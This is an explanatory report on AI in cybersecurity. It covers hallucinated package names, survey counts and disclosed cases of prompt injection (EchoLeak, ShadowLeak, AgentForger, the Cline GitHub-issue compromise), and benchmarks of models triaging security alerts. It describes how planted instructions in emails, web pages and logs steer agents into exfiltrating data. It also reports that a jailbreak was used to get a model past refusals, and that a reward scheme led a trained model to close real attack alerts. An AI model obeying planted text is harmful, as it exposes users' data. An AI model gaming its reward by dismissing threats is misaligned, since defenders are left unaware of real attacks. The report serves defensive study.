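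The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. The models in *PhantomBench* hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. An analyst who finds an unfamiliar malware name would do well to ask whether the malware exists before asking what the name means.

### Packages that do not exist

A model's false statement can also lead a programmer to install an attacker's code. Programmers install packages (bundles of ready-made code) from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and a single command installs it by name. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the command normally fails. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the command installs the attacker's package. Seth Larson of the Python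 Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names in *We Have a Package for You!*, a paper for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages the models named existed. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The models invented 205,474 different names in total, and 81% of those names were each produced by only one model.

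*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov looked up every suspect name in the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Creation dates showed whether a package had existed when the model named it.

| Model | Invented names as a share of all package mentions |
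|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, no longer stands out. The best result is about the same as the best from 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. That is surprisingly little progress. However, all five models predate Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and Churilov did not test agents that can look up a name before using it. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, and if the models had seen them in training, the true rates would be higher.

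All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. The registries already block some of these names, and PyPI's security team reported that its rules left only 41 of the names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

Attackers have used the method, but apparently not often. Of 2,282 invented package names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to protect people. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during those six months, and there was no detectable rise in registrations. However, the sample was so small that only a rise from 1% to about 10% would have been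 detectable.

Developers who run a small model on their own computer may face a greater risk. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested local coding models with 300 prompts. The models invented packages in up to 10% of cases on routine tasks and in 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit made-up names.

### Invented evidence and bad advice

Researchers can count invented package names precisely by checking them against a registry. Other false statements are harder to count. A model may report vulnerabilities that do not exist, or invent an indicator of compromise, which is a detail such as a file hash or network address that reveals an attack. A security team that searches for an invented hash will almost certainly find nothing and may wrongly conclude that its network is clean. If the team blocks an invented address that belongs to a real business, it may cut off legitimate traffic.

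Advice on containment, the steps that stop an attack from spreading, can be wrong even if every fact in it is true. If an analyst tells a model that an infected computer runs the patient monitors on a hospital ward, the model may still give the usual advice to disconnect it at once, much as it may tell someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash. Hu and colleagues did not test security incidents, so we can't infer from their error rates how often this would happen.

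### Which checks catch which errors?

Retrieval helps most when the model lacks a fact. A model with the current vulnerability database in its input does not have to recall a catalogue number, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination. They add that the model still has an incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing useful, and that retrieval may not help with mistakes such as miscounted letters. Retrieval also cannot ensure that the model uses the information in its input. The car wash question, for example, already contained everything the model needed. A retrieved document may also be false or contain a planted instruction.

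Telling a model to abstain can work well when the evidence is absent. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this with 50 questions on three older models. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still hallucinated on 6%. A program that could block its answers lowered this to 4%, but the model remained vulnerable when the evidence conflicted, which is a serious gap for a SOC, where two logs may well disagree. Abstention also leaves the work to a person each time a model declines, and it can't catch a false answer that the model gives with high confidence. Comparing two answers from one model fails if it makes the same mistake twice.

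Citations make checking faster because they show the reader where to look, but they add little if nobody checks. Models have often invented books and articles, even though the real ones tend to appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Software can catch an invented reference by searching for it, but it has more trouble detecting that a real document does not support the claim. A citation gives no protection if the document supports the claim but is itself wrong.

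A second model can check the first one's answer for errors. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about the author's own life, where the author could recognise every invention, and then had models judge the answers. Leading models reached an F1 score of 0.93 at identifying known hallucinations. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one biography, and a SOC needs to find errors that nobody has identified yet.

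A checker is also of little use if it shares the first model's mistakes. In Churilov's data, two models shared on average about 22% of their combined invented names. A checker from a different company might therefore catch many invented names, but perhaps not the 104 that all five models produced. The overlap is only a rough guide to how well a checker would perform, because recommending a package and vetting one are different tasks.

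Mechanical checks compare a claim with a record that the model did not write. For packages, software looks up the name in the registry, and the result doesn't depend on how plausible the name sounds. However, the check passes any name that an attacker has already registered, including the one with malware in Churilov's data. Raj and Sahu therefore add a classifier that flags packages that look suspicious based on their names and registry details. The two layers together catch more than an existence check alone, but the classifier can make mistakes.

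Even a simple lookup can report correct code as a hallucination. For example, Python programmers write "cv2" to use a package registered as "opencv-python". Earlier versions of Churilov's study contained this kind of error, and correcting it, along with some smaller ones, lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

Logs allow a similar check on claims about an incident. If a model reports that a laptop contacted a certain address at 3:14 a.m., software can search the SIEM for that connection. This catches invented events if the laptop was sending its logs, but not wrong interpretations of real events, such as mistaking a scheduled backup for data theft. The Licensing Oracle has the same limit, since it can only check claims against facts already recorded in structured form. For containment advice, a team can look up which systems depend on a server, but a person still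 has to judge whether disconnecting it is worth the disruption. Omissions are even harder to catch, because if a model labels a real attack as routine, its answer may contain no false detail to look up.

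## How often is prompt injection attempted in the real world?

The public evidence suggests that people plant prompt injections on the web fairly often, mostly as pranks, self-promotion or protection against bots. Attacks with confirmed victims appear to be rare, though a victim may never notice one. Injections are also harder to count than invented package names, which can be checked against a registry.

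Much of the confusion about how often prompt injection is attempted comes from mixing four kinds of evidence. Planted text shows that someone wanted to influence a model, whether or not any model followed it. A demonstration by researchers shows that an attack can work under conditions they chose. A disclosed product flaw is a weakness that researchers reported to the company responsible, ideally before anyone else found it. Only an attack with victims shows harm to people who never agreed to take part.

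### What people plant on web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count. The study searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). It looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and added targeted searches of two catalogues of internet-connected machines. Articles about prompt injection can contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the 31,206 matches. They found that about half were real injections, with 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

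Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common injections are, because the other two searches specifically targeted them. In that data, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about 8 in every million. The pages belonged to just 285 hosts, since a site owner can add the same line to thousands of pages at once.

The reviewers also judged what each instance was for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers below add up to more than the total.

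| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the model or corrupting its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

Site owners placed 78% of the instances. Thousands of these are clearly measures against bots, such as a line forbidding AI companies to train on the page, or an instruction in a sign-up form for any AI filling it in to include a certain word. Khodayari and colleagues class the largest group, disruption, as offensive, but much of it is probably defensive too. The most common wording tells the model to return random numbers, which does little for a site owner except frustrate the companies that copy the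 site, and perhaps some people who only want a summary.

54 templates account for 95% of the instances. This repetition helps anyone building a filter, but a search for known phrases naturally finds text that resembles them. It misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, instructions inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show the planted text only to AI agents. The researchers therefore call their count a lower bound. The missed injections may well include the most dangerous ones, because a competent attacker has good reason to avoid well-known phrases.

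The count also measures how much planted text exists, not how often people plant it. When the researchers checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive, 66% of those from a year earlier already contained an injection. The same line of text can therefore appear in several surveys without anyone making a new attempt.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search of several Common Crawl snapshots. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by purpose, and then had people check the results. It mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, and efforts to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners, and few used the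 more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google's malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a fast rise for three months, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000.

### Do models obey the planted text?

Khodayari and colleagues tested this with 100 different injections from their collection. They gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models included open models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families and closed models such as GPT. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. The closed models complied in 5 of their 800 trials.

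Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because, as with the CV, it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. About 87% of the planted instructions were invisible to a human visitor. Models complied less when given the full page code, but part of that drop came from errors rather than resistance. Errors ended 26% of trials on the rawest format, mostly because the page was too long for the model. In six trials, a model output a warning about the injection but still followed it.

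These figures cover ordinary planted text, most of it crude, and a model that can only write a summary. They don't show how an agent with access to email would behave, or how well a model would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting the wording, which laboratory tests measure separately.

### Flaws that researchers found first

Demonstrations show that an attack can be cheap. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026) describes a test on a bank with more than 20 million customers. The researchers transferred €0.02 to an account and put instructions in the payment's description field. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could present a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app. The bank had invited this kind of scrutiny, and the test harmed nobody.

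EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is probably the best-known case of prompt injection in a commercial product. Copilot can search an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed it later that year in *EchoLeak*. The attack began with an email to an employee. Its instructions were worded as a request to a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter.

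When the employee asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the planted email along with internal documents. Copilot could read anything the employee could. In the researchers' test, it put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee would have seen only a broken image. The attack is known as "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they did have to use Copilot.

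Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and that no customers were affected. The subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, and it did target a real product, but the only known attackers were researchers.

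Severity scores can add to the impression that a flaw has been used in an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores rate the damage the flaw could do, regardless of whether it has done any.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. Hidden instructions in an email made it find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have recorded nothing, which makes the absence of known victims weaker evidence that nobody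 exploited the flaw.

### The disclosures of July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four pieces of research disclosing flaws in AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, and argued that they shared one underlying flaw. All four show what can go wrong when an agent has access to someone's accounts, but not all of them are prompt injections.

One of the four concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could fake a user's click and start one of Claude's nine built-in tasks. These tasks could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and did so silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reported that the flaw was still present in the version released on 7 July, after Manifold had alerted Anthropic. This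 was a confused-deputy attack, but it used a fake click rather than planted text, so it would have worked even on a model that resisted every prompt injection.

AgentForger, which the security company Zenity disclosed on 23 July, is closer to the boundary. It affected ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which companies use to automate office tasks. Someone setting one up normally chooses a template, writes instructions, connects tools and tests the result. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, an attacker could trigger most of those steps through a link that also contained the agent's instructions.

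An employee who clicked the link would have created a new agent without confirming anything. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) says that the agent had the employee's access, ran with its approval steps switched off, and checked for the attacker's orders every five minutes. Aviatrix, a security vendor, says OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June, more than six weeks before it became public. SecurityWeek classes it as cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw in which a link makes a site act as if its user had asked it to. It also fits the definition of prompt injection, because the link carried text that a model followed against the user's wishes.

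A third July disclosure, BioShocking, was a prompt injection in the ordinary sense. The security company LayerX built a web page that led AI browsers to act as if they were playing a game, and in controlled tests six of them copied a user's passwords to the attacker. According to PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords*, OpenAI fixed its browser, Anthropic's fix reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller companies didn't reply.

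In August, Zenity published further attacks on Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Atlas browser that used emails and social media posts. It had reported them months earlier, but SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described them as still unpatched. Users therefore cannot count on vulnerabilities being privately reported and fixed before publication, as EchoLeak was.

### An attack that reached users

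The clearest public case of an injection that affected outsiders involved Cline, an AI coding assistant. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, and Claude read each one, including the title. Claude could also run commands on a temporary machine. That machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared stored files with the system that held the publishing credentials and published new versions every night.

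Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 and got no answer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the company removed the bug-sorting system within 30 minutes of Khan disclosing it publicly on 9 February. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one for the npm registry. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid credential to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for.

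The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The number of machines affected may be lower, because one person or automated system can download a package many times. Cline found that the attacker had not taken any user data and had left the main program unchanged. It has since abandoned the AI bug-sorting system, replaced its long-lived npm credentials and stopped sharing stored files with systems that publish software.

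Cline's account explains how an injection could have exposed the credential, but it does not identify the one that did. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) links the exposure to an injection in the title of a deleted bug report from late January, which Bargury recovered. The attacker had apparently copied the injection from Khan's tests, which were publicly visible at the time. The reconstruction is incomplete because some of the attacker's files are gone, but the timing and the recovered records fit it well.

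Bargury also concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, partly because the same account had tested a project that invites such attempts. If so, even this case is little evidence of how criminals behave. But it shows that an injection can reach thousands of people who never used the vulnerable system, and that the damage can come eight days after the developers believe they have fixed the vulnerability.

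### What criminals are doing

Criminals are interested in prompt injection, but there is little sign that they depend on it. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools for sale on criminal forums that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, and Proofpoint doubted whether an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It called the methods experimental and suggested that most criminals have little reason to switch while tricking people still works so well. This restrained assessment is more believable because Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks.

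Some criminals have put injections on live web pages. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained hidden text instructing AI systems that review advertisements to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) calls this the first reported case of its kind and says that attackers are using indirect injection. It adds that Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking system.

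Unit 42 rates the severity of an injection by what the attacker wanted, because it can rarely see whether the attack succeeded. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no agent ever reads it. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. The hidden text is clear evidence of criminal intent, but not evidence that any agent made a payment.

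Reports of "AI attacks" also include many crimes that don't involve prompt injection. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes one operator who used AI agents to automate more than 100 attacks and broke into 27 organisations. This case should not be counted as prompt injection, because the agents did what their user wanted.

### Why nobody can give a rate

There is no common duty to report prompt injections. A company that loses personal data may have to tell a regulator, but its notice need not say that a prompt injection caused the breach. Many victims would not know the cause. EchoLeak's email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and ShadowLeak sent data from a server that the victim couldn't monitor. OWASP's incident collection also lacks attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

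A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of documents that agents read in a month, and no such figure is public. The web survey can't provide the rate either, because attackers don't choose targets at random. One who wants a particular company's files can email its employees directly, and the survey doesn't measure how often that happens. It supports only a rough estimate for an assistant that reads web pages at random. About 8 in every million pages would contain an injection of a familiar kind. If the assistant obeyed about 0.6% of those injections, as the closed models did in the trials, it would follow one planted instruction for every 20 million pages, and most of those instructions would be harmless.

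Security companies' figures mostly count attempts or suspicious objects. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found tens of thousands of suspicious AI tools and thousands of malicious ones in the first half of 2026, but a tool can sit in a repository without anyone installing it. Such counts also rise when a company improves its detector or adds customers. Similarly, the burst of disclosures in July 2026 may mean that products got worse, or only that more researchers were testing them.

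The companies that run the largest assistants could answer much of this. They can see what their agents read and what actions followed, so they could publish how many documents contained an injection, how many injections the agents obeyed, and how many people lost data or money as a result. These figures would omit injections that the companies' detectors missed, but would still be far more useful than a count of suspicious web pages.

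## How reliable are language models at judging security alerts?

Researchers have measured how well language models judge security alerts, both with and without attempts to mislead them, but nobody knows how often attackers try to mislead the models that security teams use. In these tests, models could remove most of the false alarms from a queue, but they also often closed alerts from real attacks. A closed alert may never be reviewed again, so wrongly closing one can let an intruder continue unnoticed.

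### A test in which the model finds its own evidence

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, describe ALERT-BENCH, a test that resembles the work of a Tier 1 analyst. They replayed four days of logs, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. The SIEM's detection rules raised alerts, and annotations in the logs showed which ones the attack had caused. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity. The model received one alert at a time, could search the SIEM for related records, and then had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to a person.

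The researchers compared five common ways of organising the investigation. In the simplest, the model made up to three searches and then decided. In the others, it searched step by step, took a majority vote of three separate investigations, criticised its own decision, or wrote and answered checking questions before deciding. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, so the results are better evidence about methods than about the best models of late 2026.

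The simplest method did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The method with checking questions missed 70.2%, although it used more than six times as many tokens.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. When the model searched step by step, it dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts if it found at least one record and 98.6% if it found none. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong address or hour, but the model usually treated it as a sign that the alert was harmless. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records. Dismissing alerts after empty searches was also the correct decision for 937 harmless alerts, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy might never notice the problem.

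Asking the model to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-criticism corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while the checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of the reversals after self-criticism, the model had found no new records and had only reinterpreted those it already had.

At least one of the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the evidence needed to identify an attack was usually available. A team could run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did, but that would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts.

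### How AIDA reduced the misses

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, a system that divides the investigation among four roles:

1. The Strategist, a language model, chooses what to search for and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
3. The Adversary, a separate call to the model, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. It sees the proposed verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning.
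4. The Judge, another separate call, decides the case or asks for another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete signs of an attack to escalate an alert, and it needs either evidence that the activity was harmless or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case to dismiss one. In one example, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert about seven logins to a mail account within three minutes. The Adversary pointed out that none of the logins had failed and that all of them came from the same internal address, which is what would happen if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

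With the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 2 cents for the cheapest of the five methods. It also searched more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, which none of the other methods did consistently.

The large drop in misses seems to come mostly from the Strategist's instructions to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence and from the way the software records results, rather than from the debate between the roles. In a smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack, the Strategist working alone missed 4, the same number as the full system. The debate reduced false alarms from 5 to 1. The Strategist alone used less than a fifth as many tokens as the full system, so a team with a limited budget might reasonably start with it.

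Tsegai and colleagues also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. None of those alerts appeared in the reported results, but the adjustments may have given AIDA an advantage over the general-purpose methods.

### Would sorting by rule work as well?

Two of the SIEM's detection rules, one for web-server errors and one for repeated errors from the same source, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts. Neither rule raised a single harmless alert in the sample. A short script that escalated everything from these two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed 7 and raised 12. (The comparison is a calculation from the published counts and not a finding by Tsegai and colleagues.)

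The calculation shows that a system would score very well on this sample if it merely treated web errors as suspicious, so a high score does not require good judgement about individual alerts. The script itself is unsuitable for real use because it relies on hindsight, and because broken links and mistyped addresses cause the same errors every day on most networks.

The poor results also look worse than they are because the attack alerts were concentrated in two rules. Most of these alerts recorded failed web requests that the attacker made while scanning a server for hidden pages and weaknesses, and a single such request looks trivial. Even the best of the five original methods missed 91 attack alerts, but it escalated 134, and an analyst who read a few of those would probably have noticed the scan.

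The sample contained only five alerts from other stages of the attack. AIDA missed all three from a scan for other services and one of the two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but a SOC would care a great deal about an intruder with administrator rights.

AIDA's results were more reassuring on a second recording, which covered a wider range of attack activity, including password cracking and data theft. Only about 20 of the 337 alerts came from the attack. AIDA missed one of these and raised two false alarms. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this result because they could see only what the Strategist had found.

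### What happens when real attacks are rare?

Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in the main test, but the share is far lower in a working SOC. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite a measurement at one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. They also describe the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection more than two decades ago. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, because there is so much more harmless activity to misclassify.

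The share of escalated alerts that are real is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of all alerts that come from attacks, $r$ is the share of attack alerts the system escalates, and $f$ is the share of harmless alerts it escalates. In the main test, AIDA's $r$ was 218/225, or 96.9%, and its $f$ was 12/1,022, or about 1.2%. The first row of the table shows the test result. The other two rows are calculations that assume AIDA would keep the same error rates elsewhere.

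| Alerts from attacks | False alarms | Attack alerts escalated | Share of escalated alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 in 1,247 | 12 | 218 | 95% |
| 10 in 10,000 | About 117 | About 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 117 | About 1 | Under 1% |

The figure of 117 is rough. It is based on only 12 false alarms, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 67 to 204. The assumption behind it is also generous, since three detection rules raised 96% of the harmless alerts in the test, and a large company may have hundreds of rules.

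Reducing 10,000 alerts to about 127 would still save a lot of work. But analysts would see about 12 false alarms for every real attack and might start dismissing escalations out of habit. If attacks cause 10 in 10,000 alerts, the system could escalate only about 0.1% of harmless alerts, roughly a twelfth of AIDA's rate, for half of its escalations to be real attacks.

The simplest of the five original methods came close to that. Judging from its published scores, it escalated only one harmless alert in the sample. By the same calculation, out of 10,000 alerts it would send analysts about 10 false alarms and 6 of the 10 real attack alerts, and close the other 4. One false alarm is far too little data for a reliable estimate, but the comparison shows that the system with the higher test score is not necessarily the better choice. A team with very few analysts might prefer the shorter list if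 each attack raises several alerts and so has several chances of being noticed.

### Why do other tests give different answers?

Models can look more reliable when a test gives them the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) supplied each alert with a file of the relevant network traffic. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, performed well overall on two sets of alerts. Because the models already had the right file, they could not fail by searching in the wrong place, which was a common failure in ALERT-BENCH. Half of the 100 alerts in the larger set were real, so the results also don't show how the models would perform when real attacks are rare.

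The study also included longer investigations, in which a model had to work out what an intruder had done. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 82% of the questions correctly per incident, but got every question right in only 8 of 25 incidents. GPT-5 sometimes stopped with a policy-violation error, and the researchers used a jailbreak to get it through the test, a workaround an analyst would not want to need during a real incident.

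Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found the opposite problem from ALERT-BENCH. They gave five models detailed activity logs from individual computers, in 400-line chunks. In one set of logs, every model caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the harmless chunks as malicious, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. Unusual file names and bursts of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms.

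The difference probably comes largely from what each test showed the model. In ALERT-BENCH the model began with one alert, often an unremarkable one, and could easily find nothing else. Anand and colleagues gave it hundreds of log lines at once, which nearly always include something odd. Their scoring also widened the gap, because a model got credit for an attack if it flagged any chunk of the log containing it, while every harmless chunk it flagged counted as an error.

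Results also varied with data format. On a second set of logs, GPT-5 mini caught 2 of 5 attacks when it read a compact version of the records, but 3 of 3 when it read raw Linux logs. With so few attacks, a single answer can change the result substantially, but a SOC that changes its log format would still be wise to retest its model.

Tests on data from working SOCs are rare. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts, and only a small share had evidence from real use. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) is one exception, using several thousand investigations from companies' SOCs. A single agent with search tools had a false-positive rate of 24.9%. Several specialised agents working together lowered it to 14.2%, but took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. Dividing the work also reduced false alarms in the smaller AIDA experiment. If the 14.2% is the share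 of harmless alerts that were escalated, the usual meaning of a false-positive rate, the multi-agent system would raise about 1,400 false alarms per 10,000 harmless alerts.

### How many attacks disappear from the queue?

Because one attack often raises several alerts, the number of alerts a model closes by mistake doesn't show how many attacks go unnoticed. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) counted both in a simulation of a large technology company, based on Google's public descriptions of its systems. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model decided which alerts analysts would see. In a two-day run, the conventional software detected 39 attacks.

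| Model that screened the alerts | False positives per day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but Gemini 4 also filtered out nearly a third of the detected attacks before analysts could see them, and the smaller model filtered out 44%.

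The models made these errors by judging real evidence of an attack to be harmless, not by hallucinating. No answer cited an event that was missing from the evidence, so software that checked every cited event against the logs would have found nothing wrong.

Canale then limited what the model could decide. The conventional software gave each alert a risk score and sent the riskiest to analysts without using the model. The model could close any other alert only if it stated at least 90% confidence that the activity was harmless. Canale also improved the conventional software, partly by linking signals from related accounts and machines.

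Over three simulated two-day periods, the new system detected 127 of 209 attacks. Analysts would have seen 102 of these regardless of the model's decisions. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and it hid none of them. It also reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 per day. Gemini 4 mistakenly closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new periods, it hid 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

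These results support using a model for triage if its mistakes can't easily hide an attack. They also show that detection depends heavily on the software that raises the alerts, because the model can't escalate an alert that no rule has raised. The complete system found 88% of the kinds of attack for which Canale had tuned the detection rules, but only 17% of the kinds left out of the tuning. The simulation was also easier than real conditions in some ways, since it had complete logs and reliable records of who owned each device.

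Training a model specifically for triage can make it more likely to close real attacks. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false positive and 0 for sending one to review. Closing an attack cost 1 point, and sending one to review earned 0.5. If an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack, closing it earns on average

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

and sending it to review earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore pays better whenever $p$ is below 0.4. Few security teams would want to ignore an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack.

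Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of kinds it had not seen. Afterwards it wrongly closed between 43% and 86%, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward may explain the increase but could not test this directly. Hallucination involves a similar scoring problem, in which a model does best by guessing because it loses too little for a wrong answer.

### Why do logs contain text chosen by attackers?

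Anand and colleagues did not test attackers who try to deceive the model, but a real attacker could easily try by putting text in the logs. A web server records the address each visitor requests and whatever browser name the visitor's software sends. A login system can record whatever username someone types, even if no such account exists. Analysts need these records to see exactly what an intruder attempted.

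This means an attacker can put an instruction for the model in the same request as the attack, without a password or access to the network. The SIEM will store the instruction until a model reads it. In a SOC, the defender's own equipment collects the text and delivers it to the model, whereas an attacker who plants text on a web page has to hope that someone's assistant visits the page.

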